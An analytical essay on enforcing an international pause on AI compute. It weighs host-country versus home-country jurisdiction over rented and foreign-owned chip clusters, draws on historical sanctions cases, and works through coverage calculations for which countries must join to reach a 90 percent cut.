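A Chinese regulator could stop ByteDance's training in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent. It would tell the head office to end the training, the head office would instruct the subsidiary that holds the contract, and engineers would cancel the jobs over the internet.

Some Chinese laws and regulations already apply to conduct abroad, but they would support a pause only in part:

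- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Officials might use it to find out what a company runs abroad, but it isn't a general power to stop commercial computing.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 imposes liability for handling data abroad in ways that harm China's national security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations. To use it against a training run, Beijing would have to argue that the run causes that kind of harm.
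- The overseas investment rules of 2018 extend to investments that Chinese companies make through foreign companies they control, and sensitive projects need approval. Beijing could use them to delay or block a new data centre such as TikTok's in Thailand. They fit rental contracts poorly, because a company that rents computing time doesn't acquire the data centre.

None of these laws requires a Malaysian or Japanese provider to obey orders from Beijing. If Tencent gives up its contract for the 15,000 chips, the provider can rent them to somebody else.

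But Beijing could instead tell Tencent to keep the contract and leave the chips idle. This might work if the contract reserves particular machines for Tencent, because the provider may then have no right to give them to another customer while Tencent keeps paying. If the contract only promises a certain amount of computing time, the provider could probably sell the unused hours. Long reservations may therefore give a user's home government more control over the chips than ownership alone would suggest, though someone would have to pay for the idle machines.

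### What Washington could order

The US government can order an American provider, such as Oracle, to cut off a Chinese customer or shut down the machines. It has no such authority over Aolani, Nscale or Tencent's Japanese provider, so it relies on its authority over the chips instead.

The November rule's threshold for renting to Chinese companies equals roughly 300 B200s. ByteDance's Norwegian contract is more than six times that size, Tencent's is nearly 50 times, and the planned Malaysian cluster is more than 100 times. Signing through a Singaporean subsidiary doesn't avoid the rule, and moving headquarters to Hong Kong wouldn't either, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

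The Bureau of Industry and Security commits in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to reviewing licence applications under this customer control case by case, so a licence is still possible. For chips already in place, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must apply.

Providers may also have to worry about past rentals. BIS's new reading of its 2023 headquarters test puts any provider with one dominant Chinese tenant at risk, even though in May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as neither secret nor illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises the new reading as retroactive.

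The rule had effects within weeks. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had told partners, including the server makers Dell and Supermicro, about a temporary halt in server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lenders, citing due diligence, delayed loans to a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to unnamed sources in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. The start-up Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI, a competitor, warned that the time between its own major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

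Washington can therefore disrupt Chinese training on foreign-owned machines, but the machines will stand idle only if their providers find no other customers. One chip-industry insider told Yicai Global that the Southeast Asian market could not absorb the computing capacity without Chinese demand. But training customers don't need to be nearby, so a provider could look for them on other continents.

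The restrictions may also weaken American control over time. If Chinese companies move their work to Chinese chips at home, only Beijing will be able to stop that work. If Southeast Asian providers also turn to Chinese chips, which one data-centre expert considers possible, Washington could lose the item-based control it has over their clusters. Neither change would be quick, because Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet domestic demand, and those chips are still less capable than Nvidia's.

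### How rented chips change the count

The choice between counting by location, owner or user matters more for these chips than for most:

| Capacity | By location | By owner's home country | By user's ultimate headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance through Aolani, 36,000 B200s planned | Malaysia | Aolani's home country, in Southeast Asia | China |
| Tencent's deal, 15,000 B200s | Japan, if the provider installs them there | Japan | China |
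| ByteDance through Nscale, over 2,000 B200s | Norway | United Kingdom | China |
| ByteDance through Oracle, number not public | Malaysia, for chips in DayOne's Johor sites | United States, if Oracle owns them | China |

Epoch AI's figures for Chinese ownership include smuggled chips but exclude compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. By those figures, Chinese owners held nearly 9 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Counting 670,000 to 1 million H100e of rented compute under China instead of the owners' countries would bring China's share by use to about 12 to 14 percent.

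The nationality of a chip's owner can be disputed. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, grew out of an offshore entity that the Chinese gaming and cloud firm 7Road set up with Chinese government money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Megaspeed acquired as much as $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. US officials allege that it sent the hardware to sites in Indonesia and Malaysia, where Chinese users may have had access to it. If that account of Megaspeed's origins is right, counting chips by where their owner is incorporated would assign these to Singapore, while counting by who controls the owner might assign them to China. A data-centre company belonging to the American investment firm Bain Capital has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant, so a landlord can force a cluster out of its building even if it owns none of the chips.

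For a pause, counting chips by owner better shows who can switch them off, but a treaty that covered only owners and operators would miss companies that rent compute. Suppose China joined and Japan did not. China would stop the chips on its own territory and those its companies owned or operated abroad, but Tencent could keep training with its Japanese provider, because a renter is neither an owner nor an operator. Negotiators would also have to require each party to stop its companies from renting compute in countries outside the agreement.

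## Decide who prevails when host and home governments disagree

A country that stays out of a pause may order a foreign company to keep its local cluster running after the company's home government has told it to shut the cluster down. The closest court precedents concern truck trailers and oil equipment, and in the two leading European cases the host country's courts overrode the American order. But a cluster is much easier to disable from abroad than a trailer factory, so the home country would probably prevail in the first days, and the host's position would strengthen over the following months.

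### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

Most shareholders of Fruehauf-France, a French company, were Americans affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary for law students, the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France to export to China. The United States then banned all trade with China, even by foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. When American officials began to investigate, the group's international arm told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused and threatened to sue.

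The company's French directors, a minority on the board, went to a French commercial court. Berliet accounted for 40 percent of the company's exports, and cancelling could have led to more than five million francs in damages. If the company had then collapsed, over 600 employees would have lost their jobs. The American directors replied that a court had no authority to interfere in management on behalf of a minority.

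The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the contract. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment, reasoning that a judge should protect the company's interests, even against its majority shareholders. The judges did not have to decide whether American law could apply in France, because ordinary company law allowed them to remove the subsidiary from its owners' control. The US Treasury accepted that the Americans no longer controlled Fruehauf-France and took no further action.

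The Treasury had little to act on except the subsidiaries' American shareholders. Corcoran, in *The Trading With the Enemy Act*, observes that Washington had apparently never tried to use its claimed authority directly on foreign subsidiaries, and preferred to put pressure on those shareholders. In December 1969 it began to let the subsidiaries sell China non-strategic goods that were not of American origin, but it did so under a general licence, which preserved its claim of jurisdiction. As of 2020, American sanctions on Iran and Cuba still covered foreign companies that Americans own or control, according to Wiggin and Dana's *The Aggressive Extraterritorial Reach of U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2020).

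A host country that wanted to keep a cluster running might not be able to use the same route. A Malaysian subsidiary wholly owned by an American cloud company has no minority shareholders, and its directors may all work for the parent. If nobody inside the subsidiary objects, the home country's order may take effect. In a well-known Canadian example that Corcoran mentions, an American-controlled company could not get permission to sell 1,000 motor vehicles to China.

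### Sensor and the Siberian pipeline

A larger conflict began after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas transmission equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that manufactured under American licences. The European Community (1982) protested that the extension violated international law.

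Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company with an American ultimate parent. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor then refused to deliver, citing the American embargo, and the buyer sued in The Hague.

On 17 September 1982 the judge ordered Sensor to deliver, after considering and rejecting the grounds on which the United States might have had jurisdiction:

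- Nationality did not help, because Sensor was formed under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries recognised companies by where they were incorporated.
- The protective principle applied only to threats to a state's security or creditworthiness, as Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*, summarises the ruling. An aim of foreign policy wasn't enough.
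- The effects doctrine failed because a sale of Dutch equipment to the Soviet Union had no direct harmful effect inside the United States.

One judge made this decision in urgent proceedings, so it has limited weight as a precedent. But it addressed international law, which the French courts had avoided. A government ordering a pause could argue that its security was at stake, and might do better on that ground than Washington did in 1982. The reasoning on nationality would still protect a cluster operator that was a local company.

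The sharpest confrontation was over Dresser Industries of Dallas. Its French subsidiary had a contract to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline, and the French government ordered it to go ahead, as Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), a comment in support of the American position, reported at the time. Appleton describes what followed:

1. On 26 August 1982 the subsidiary shipped three compressors. Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department asked for an order denying the subsidiary access to all American exports, and it obtained one that day.
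2. Twelve days later, the department narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment and technology.
3. In September and October it issued similar orders against companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany that had also shipped equipment.
4. On 13 November it lifted the pipeline controls altogether. The American courts had refused to suspend the order against Dresser's subsidiary, but had not decided whether the United States had jurisdiction.

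Dresser argued that the United States should not punish a company for obeying a French order. The Reagan administration replied that Dresser had encouraged France to issue it. The president of Dresser's compressor group admitted that he could have told the subsidiary to disobey the order and had chosen to disregard the American controls. A company that would lose money in a compute pause might likewise invite a host government to order it to keep working.

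Appleton calls the sanctions "an overwhelming failure", partly because foreign subsidiaries and licensees shipped the equipment anyway. The original ban had stopped General Electric from exporting the rotors that European suppliers needed (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but the German company AEG-Kanis shipped turbines containing rotors made under a General Electric licence. Leading AI accelerators have fewer substitutes than those rotors did, so Washington would have more leverage over a cluster's future supply than it had over the pipeline.

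### Blocking laws

France had to order one company to ship its compressors. A blocking law applies more broadly, forbidding people and companies to obey specified foreign laws. The EU adopted one, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya.

Suppose that Congress ordered a pause and the EU rejected it. An American cloud company's Finnish subsidiary would come under the regulation because it is incorporated in the EU. The process would work as follows:

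1. The European Commission adds the American statute to the regulation's annex. Until then the regulation doesn't apply to it.
2. The subsidiary must inform the Commission within 30 days if the statute affects its interests.
3. It may not comply with the statute, either actively or "by deliberate omission", unless the Commission gives permission. To get permission, it must show that disobeying would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's.
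4. Customers who lose money because of the American statute can sue whoever caused the loss. Each member state sets its own penalties for companies that comply.

The first step took three months in 2018. The United States announced on 8 May that it would restore sanctions on Iran, and the EU's updated annex took effect on 7 August. With a similar delay during a pause, the regulation would not apply to the American order for three months. The regulation also might not cover a Finnish cluster that serves only Finnish customers, because the EU wrote it to protect trade between Europe and other countries.

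A more serious weakness is that the regulation binds the Finnish subsidiary but not its American parent. If the parent's engineers in Seattle revoke the subsidiary's access, the subsidiary loses the use of the machines without having complied with any order itself.

China's Ministry of Commerce issued comparable rules in January 2021. A Chinese company must report within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country. Officials from several ministries then assess the law, and the commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with it. Companies may apply for an exemption, and a company harmed because another obeyed the foreign law may sue for compensation. Because the rules concern business with third countries, they would fit a Chinese operator serving customers in Malaysia better than one serving Chinese customers from a cluster in China.

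Neither government has often enforced these rules. China's ministry issued no prohibition orders in the first four years. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against the bank BAWAG, which had closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American investor was buying it. Austria dropped the case after the bank obtained an American exemption that let it reopen the accounts.

Customers can rely on the EU regulation in court even if governments don't enforce it. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bank could rely on the regulation in a civil case. If the evidence suggested that Telekom was complying with the sanctions, Telekom would have to prove that it had another reason for ending the contracts. But national courts must consider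 whether continuing the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses. A European customer could therefore challenge a cloud company that stopped its service during a pause, but it might not win.

The French think tank Institut Montaigne finds that European companies prefer complying with American rules to obeying the European measures meant to block them. A blocking law can give a company a legal excuse to continue business that American rules forbid, but it can't make that business profitable. Companies fear large fines and, above all, losing access to the American market and financial system.

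### When the host orders the stop

Now suppose Malaysia joins a pause and the United States does not. Malaysia orders an American company's cluster to stop, and the United States orders the company to keep it running. This legal conflict is easier to resolve than the reverse case, because under *Lotus* only Malaysia may send officials to the site. The technicians there would also face arrest if they followed the American order.

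The company could try to satisfy both governments by moving the work to clusters elsewhere. That would preserve its business, but the Malaysian chips would still be idle, so the pause would reduce the world's usable compute by their capacity. The company could evade the order by shipping the chips out of Malaysia, unless Malaysia refused an export permit.

The US government could retaliate with tariffs or by refusing future chip licences, and the company might claim compensation under an investment treaty if its corporate structure qualified. Tribunals usually award money after the event, so even a successful claim wouldn't restart the machines in time. Malaysia would have to decide whether the pause was worth these risks.

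China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining shows that a host government can stop computing quickly but has trouble keeping all of it stopped. University of Cambridge researchers estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July, then returned to about 22 percent by September, apparently because many miners had resumed in secret. Others had moved their machines abroad. A large AI cluster is much harder to hide or move than a warehouse of mining machines, but smaller AI installations might survive a ban in the same way.

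### Control of the machines

Each government has practical ways to stop a cluster, whatever a court decides. The table assumes a cluster that an American company owns and runs through a local subsidiary.

| Means of control | Held by | In the first week | After a year | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and seizure | Host | Officials control the building and everyone in it | Unchanged | Parent locks the machines from abroad |
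| Grid connection | Host | Power stops, apart from backup generators | Unchanged | Owner tries to move the chips |
| Parent's managers | Home | Head office cancels the work | Weak if an administrator runs the subsidiary | Host replaces the local management |
| Software and accounts | Home | Local staff may lose access | Weaker if the host's engineers have rebuilt the system | Host recruits engineers and installs other software |
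| Spare parts | Home | Little effect | Some failed chips stay out of use | Host takes parts from other machines or smuggles them in |
| Future chips | Home | No effect on installed chips | The cluster doesn't grow | Host looks for another supplier |
| Sanctions | Home | Banks and customers may withdraw | Depends on how many countries take part | Host adopts a blocking law or subsidises the cluster |

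The operator needs both the host country's electricity and the parent company's cooperation to keep the machines running, at least at first. A dispute will therefore tend to favour a pause by leaving the cluster idle in the short term, whichever government wanted it stopped.

Cloud companies use central software, called the control plane, to manage machines and decide what runs on them. S&P Global, the financial information company, considers it the most important component for sovereignty: "Whoever controls the control plane controls the infrastructure." A host government can reduce its exposure by requiring trusted local staff to operate this software, which would make it harder for the parent company to carry out an order from its own government.

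American technology companies have already withdrawn services across borders. In October 2019 Adobe said it would deactivate its Venezuelan customers' accounts to comply with an American executive order, but it reversed the decision later that month after receiving a US licence. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored access within days. That September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing how the unit used them.

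These cases show that a head office can quickly cut off a foreign customer. They are weaker evidence about a pause, because they involved particular accounts and services rather than a whole cluster, and no host government had seized the hardware. The Indian case also suggests that a foreign customer can quickly get a service back if it can go to a local court and the supplier wants to stay in the country.

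### Holding a pause for one to two years

The best argument for relying on nationality is speed. Because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, a single government could reach much of it through five head offices, and those companies already know where their machines are. Richardson and colleagues add that operators could keep records for governments and verify what AI developers do with the compute. An operator could therefore stop a developer's work and report whether it resumed.

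Home governments can also pressure individuals. Corcoran reports that the US Treasury apparently thought it could threaten an American with prosecution merely for sitting on the board of a foreign subsidiary that traded with Cuba. He doubted that the law supported this, since it required a wilful violation, but the threat helped to discourage trade that American regulations otherwise allowed. A cluster's American managers might react the same way to an ambiguous order and stop more activity than the law required.

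Speed matters less after the first few weeks. If the host wants the cluster to run, it can use the following months to appoint an administrator, hire engineers and rebuild the software. Withholding spare parts wouldn't prevent this. If the cluster started with 10,000 H100e and lost a tenth of its working chips each year, with no replacements, it would still have 9,000 after one year and 8,100 after two.

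The threat to withhold future chips has a similar problem. If the pause also halts deliveries to everyone, the threat adds nothing to the host's losses while the pause lasts. Washington would have to threaten to keep excluding the host after the pause ends, and the host would have to believe that the exclusion would last.

Sanctions can work for longer, but their record is mixed. Washington has kept sanctions on Cuba for decades, but it withdrew the pipeline controls 79 days after it first penalised Dresser's subsidiary. A pause would have to last at least 365 days. One difference is that the pipeline controls hurt companies in several allied countries, whose governments resisted together. Corcoran expected other countries to object less to the American rules on Rhodesia, which implemented a United Nations embargo. A host defying a broad pause agreement would be more isolated than France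 was in 1982.

Location is the stronger basis for a pause that has to last. A host government that supports the pause can disconnect the site, seal the halls and send inspectors every month for two years. It doesn't need the parent company's cooperation, and it would keep its authority over the chips even if they were sold or the contracts changed. The pause would take longer to start, because each country would have to identify its clusters and make sure its officials had the power to close them. Physical control would also make a host hard to stop if it changed its mind and wanted to turn the machines back on.

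Host governments sometimes take over foreign-owned technology companies. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to give itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. An Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive and placed nearly all the shares under a custodian's management. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, and the factory's managers told staff to follow local instructions instead of those from the Dutch head office. The head office stopped sending the factory silicon wafers. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the company remained split.

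The Dutch government quickly gained power over the company at home, but neither it nor the court could enforce its orders at the Chinese factory. The case suggests that during a pause, a takeover can begin within days and the home country will respond first by cutting off supplies. An AI cluster is less vulnerable to a supply cutoff than a factory, because it can keep computing without regular deliveries of materials.

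A pause would also make it more tempting for a host government to seize foreign-owned clusters. Suppose a host has 1 percent of the world's AI compute, most of it foreign-owned. If it seizes those clusters and keeps them running while the pause cuts the world's running compute to 10 percent of its previous level, it will have a tenth of the AI compute still in use.

The host might not be able to use that compute well, because it would also need researchers and data, and the foreign owner could erase its models and software before losing access. A government that only wanted to protect jobs and tax revenue might accept compensation for the idle site instead, but one that wanted the AI capability for itself would be less likely to. Advance consent to a shutdown therefore matters most in countries that have both large foreign-owned clusters and the engineers to run them.

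## Work out which countries must join to reach 90 percent

To reach 90 percent on present figures, a pause that covers only chips located in participating countries must include the United States, China and the hosts of nearly half the remaining compute. If American companies also shut down the machines they run abroad, the United States and China might just reach 90 percent by themselves. They would fall short if those companies run slightly less foreign compute than the best available estimate suggests, or if a few of them disobey.

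### Four ways to count coverage

Imagine a table of the world's AI compute with a row for each host country and a column for each owner's home country. Let x(h, o) be the percentage of the world total that stands in country h and belongs to companies from country o, and let S be the set of countries that join the pause. Coverage can then mean four things:

| Rule | Formula | Compute it counts |
|---|---|---|
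| Hosted | H(S) = sum of x(h, o) for every h in S | Everything on members' territory |
| Owned | O(S) = sum of x(h, o) for every o in S | Everything members' companies own, anywhere |
| Both | B(S) = sum of x(h, o) where h and o are both in S | What members' companies own on members' territory |
| Either | E(S) = H(S) + O(S) − B(S) | Everything that a member hosts or its companies own |

The last formula subtracts B(S) because some chips, such as Microsoft's in Texas, are in both the hosted and owned totals and would otherwise be counted twice. To count by operator instead, let o stand for the operator's home country.

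Suppose that only the United States and China join. The United States hosts 72 percent of the world's AI compute, China 10 percent and all other countries 18 percent. Suppose also that companies from outside the two countries own 3 of the 72 points in the United States (a point is 1 percent of the world total), that Chinese companies own everything in China and nothing elsewhere, and that American companies own 8.6 points in other countries. Then:

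- Hosted: 72 + 10 = 82
- Owned: 69 + 10 + 8.6 = 87.6
- Both: 69 + 10 = 79
- Either: 82 + 87.6 − 79 = 90.6

The "both" and "either" totals differ by 11.6 points, which represent compute that a member and a non-member can each claim jurisdiction over. Three of those points are in the United States, where officials can cut the power. The other 8.6 are in countries outside the pause, whose governments may order the machines to keep running and would be more likely to succeed as the months passed. The "either" rule is therefore more accurate for the first weeks of a pause than for its second year.

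### From coverage to the size of the cut

The cut is the share of compute that stops. It equals coverage multiplied by compliance, the fraction of covered compute that operators switch off. With 95 percent coverage and 95 percent compliance, the cut is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90 percent. With 90 percent coverage, a 90 percent cut would require perfect compliance.

Exemptions reduce the cut as much as cheating does. If members let hospitals, power companies and armed forces keep 5 percent of the covered compute running, compliance can't exceed 95 percent.

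The formula also assumes that compute outside the pause stays constant. In the example, 5 points are outside the members' reach and another 4.75 within their reach keep running, for a total of 9.75. If non-members expanded their compute by half, the total would rise to 12.25 points and the cut would shrink to just under 88 percent.

Buterin's upper figure, a 99 percent cut in the world's AI compute, would be possible only if non-members held at most 1 percent of it in total. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor alone may hold nearly 2 percent, and if it does, Malaysia would have to join.

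### The United States, China and the other 18 percent

The United States and China host 82 percent of AI compute. For the pause to cover 90 percent by location, countries that host at least 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points must also join.

Jurisdiction over American companies could replace the participation of those host countries. If American companies run a fraction f of the remaining 18 points and obey Washington, coverage is 82 + 18f percent, which reaches 90 percent when f is 8/18, or about 44 percent. In the operator study by Richardson and colleagues, American companies ran 48 percent of the investment outside the United States. Using that share for f gives 82 + 18 × 0.48 = 90.6 percent.

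Applying the 48 percent to the 18 points is an assumption, because it measures investment, some of it only planned, rather than working chips. It also covers projects in China, which the 18 points exclude. Chinese companies' projects at home made up about 4 percent of the investment. Without them, the American share would be 48/96, or 50 percent, and coverage would be 91 percent. Using the study's figure for AI projects, 56 percent, would raise coverage to 92.1 percent.

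As a separate check, ownership data show that American companies owned at least 11 of the 22 percentage points in third countries at the end of 2025, which is also half. But if the true figure were three points lower, the American share would be 8/22, or 36 percent, and coverage today would be only about 88.5 percent. The evidence is therefore consistent with the two countries reaching 90 percent but doesn't establish it.

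Even if 48 percent is right, the American companies would have to shut down nearly all their foreign machines. They would have 8.64 points of compute abroad, and 8 of those points would have to be shut down for the pause to reach 90 percent coverage. Coverage would fall below 90 percent if more than about 7 percent of that foreign compute kept running because a host country seized it or a company sold it to a local firm beforehand.

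A real cut of 90 percent requires more members, because at 95 percent compliance, coverage has to reach 94.7 percent. If the pause relied on location alone, the hosts of 12.7 of the 18 points would have to join. Fewer hosts would be enough if American companies also obeyed in countries that stayed out. The companies would already have stopped 0.48 of each point, so a new host would add only 0.52 per point, and raising coverage from 90.6 to 94.7 percent would take hosts with about 8 points. A perfectly obeyed pause would need roughly the same number of hosts without the companies' help.

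If China didn't join, its 10 percent share would use up the whole allowance for non-members, so every other country would have to join and comply perfectly. With 95 percent compliance, the cut would be 85.5 percent. Jurisdiction over American companies wouldn't make up the difference, because they own almost no compute in China. Without the United States, all other hosts together could cover at most 28 percent.

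### If China has 5 or 15 percent

China's share is uncertain enough to change the result. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, leaving out smuggled chips. At the other extreme, if smuggling was at the top of the estimated range and the customs count missed all of it, China hosts nearly 15 percent. The table keeps the American share at 72 and takes any change in China's share from the rest of the world:

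| China's share | Other countries' share | US and China by location | Points needed from other hosts | Share of other countries' compute that US firms must run instead | Coverage if they run 48% | Maximum without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 77 | 13 | 57% | 88.0 | 95 |
| 10 | 18 | 82 | 8 | 44% | 90.6 | 90 |
| 15 | 13 | 87 | 3 | 23% | 93.2 | 85 |

If China has a smaller share of the world's compute, a two-country pause is harder, because more of the compute is in countries that haven't joined. But it is also easier to leave China out. If China's share were 5 percent, the other countries could reach 90 percent without it, as long as any other host countries that stayed out had no more than 5 percent in total.

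The result depends on which countries' shares rise or fall to offset a change in China's. If China has 5 percent and the United States and all other countries split the remaining 95 in their present proportions, the United States has 76 percent and the others 19. The United States and China together then have 81 percent by location, or 90.1 percent if chips that American companies own in other countries are included. With China at 15 percent, the same method gives 83 and 91.2 percent, so most of the difference in the table disappears.

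*Trends in AI Supercomputers* used an older list of known clusters that was much less complete than the customs count. On that list, the United States hosted 75 percent and China 15, so the two would reach 90 percent by location without companies or other host countries joining.

A country's share also depends on the unit the agreement uses. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, calculates that Chinese companies own 11.5 percent of world AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5 percent measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work. China would therefore count for about twice as much under a treaty that limited megawatts as under one that limited computing capacity.

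### Adding other hosts

Ideally one would rank the remaining hosts by size and add them until the total passed 90. The public figures allow only a rough version, since they come from different sources and dates:

| Host added | Share | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 72 | Customs count |
| China | 10 | 82 | Customs count |
| Europe, including Britain and Norway | 5 | 87 | Europe 2031's estimate, in gigawatts |
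| Malaysia | 1.8 | 88.8 | DayOne Nusajaya alone, as estimated in October |
| India | 1.6 | 90.4 | A news outlet's figure without a source |

Malaysia's true share may be higher because the table counts only one site there. It may also be lower, because only about half of that site appeared to be running in January. The table omits Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states, which could replace India or Malaysia if they host enough compute.

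The European figure may be too high. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have about 2 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2026, and it puts the world total at about 30 GW at the start of that year. If the world total grew 2.2-fold a year, as the paper estimates, it would reach 66 GW by the end of 2026, and Europe would have about 3 percent of it. But the paper's database leaves out ordinary cloud data centres, which may hold enough accelerators to explain part of the gap between this share and the one in the table. If Europe's share is 3 percent, the running total in the table ends at 88.4 percent.

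The European Union could bring in 27 countries with one decision if its members agreed to act together. Its share is smaller than Europe's 5 points because Britain is outside the EU, and so is Norway, one of the Nordic countries, which currently have most of Europe's AI compute. The EU's refusal wouldn't block a pause by itself, because countries that don't join can hold up to 10 points, but it would use up several of them. If it refused, the EU could also use its blocking law against American companies that tried to shut down their European sites.

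No other host appears large enough to block a pause alone. A group of medium-sized hosts, such as Europe, Malaysia, India and the Gulf states, could block one together if they held more than 10 percent of the total. Negotiators would have to keep such a group from forming, which may be harder than persuading any single country.

### How the shares could shift

The calculation will go out of date quickly. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute triples from 100 units to 300, and 25 percent of the new chips go to countries other than the United States and China. Those countries' holdings would grow from 18 units to 68, or about 23 percent of the total. The United States and China would host only about 77 percent, and adding 48 percent of the remainder would bring coverage to about 88 percent, short of the 90 percent target.

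The stock of AI compute could triple between one round of negotiations and the next. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. At the slower growth rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, about 2.5-fold a year, tripling takes about 14 months.

Third countries may get less than a quarter of new chips. The United States took about 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so if China took 10 percent, only 12 percent went to everyone else. At that rate, third countries' share of all compute would fall from 18 to 14 percent as the stock tripled. The United States and China would then cover 86 percent by location, and nearly 93 percent counting what American companies own in third countries. If third countries instead got more than about 20 percent of new chips over the same growth, the two could no longer reach 90 percent, assuming American companies own 48 percent of the compute in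 third countries.

Europe 2031 projects modest changes. For 2031, its forecast gives the United States a little under 70 percent of AI compute capacity in gigawatts, China about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries 11 percent. The United States and China would together have 84 percent by location, so reaching 90 percent would require countries hosting another 6 percent. Europe and the United Arab Emirates would be enough if the UAE completed the 5 GW it has announced, which would be about 1.3 percent of the expected total of 373 GW.

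In a second version of the forecast, Europe tries to catch up and reaches 15 percent, mostly by taking share from the United States. The United States and China would then have about 74 percent between them, so countries hosting another 16 percent would have to join to reach 90 percent. European governments that build data centres to depend less on Washington would also become much more important to any future pause.

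### What a tenth of the world's compute can do

A successful 90 percent pause could leave about as much compute running as OpenAI had for all its research, training and services. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and a tenth of that is 2 million. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million, and Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had half a million in use for Anthropic. It is fairer to compare OpenAI with the 12 to 16 million H100e that were actually running, a tenth of which is 1.2 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of that operating total at 10 to 15 percent.

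The remaining 10 percent would be spread across many countries and owners, most of whom would have customers to serve, so nobody could easily combine it for one training run. But part of it might be enough to train a leading model, since xAI built leading models with 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, around 4 or 5 percent of the compute in operation at the time.

The amount of computing that a 90 percent target leaves out grows with the world total. A tenth of the roughly 32 million H100e in September 2026 would be 3.2 million, and the longer governments wait to start, the larger that amount becomes.

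Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject percentages for this reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and forbid any cluster larger than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a cluster of 10,000 H100e, like the hypothetical one in Malaysia, would need a little over two days. That cluster is about 0.03 percent of the world's AI compute, too little to noticeably change any of the coverage figures above.

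Better algorithms would also weaken a pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the 10 percent of compute left running could do after one year what 30 percent could have done at the start, and after two years what 90 percent could have. The rate would probably slow, because the pause would idle chips that researchers use to test new methods. These gains explain why the draft's sponsors thought they also had to restrict research, which Buterin's soft pause does not do.

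Whether a 90 percent cut is enough depends on its purpose. Buterin wants a year or two to prepare defences, and a large reduction helps with that even if some training continues. MIRI wants to prevent a particular system from being built until it is safe, possibly for decades, and one overlooked cluster could defeat that aim.

### Relocation to countries outside the pause

Companies could respond to a pause by moving their work, their chips or their orders for new chips to non-members. Moving work matters least, because if the non-members' machines are already busy, a company that rents them displaces another customer and total computing stays the same. Moving work may still defeat the purpose of the pause, because companies would have the most reason to move the training of leading models, which might displace harmless work.

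Prices would encourage companies to move their work. GPU rents rose about 30 percent in early 2026, when large AI developers were competing for GPUs, even though supply was still growing fast. If the pause removed nine tenths of the supply, a host outside it could charge far more, so staying out would be most profitable when the pause was working.

If owners shipped 1 percent of the world's chips from members to non-members with the electricity to run them, the compute in use would rise from 10 points to 11, a gain of a tenth for the countries outside. An estimated 3 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were smuggled to China, so shipments of this size are possible. Host countries that joined would need to require export permits, as Malaysia does, and have officials check what was leaving.

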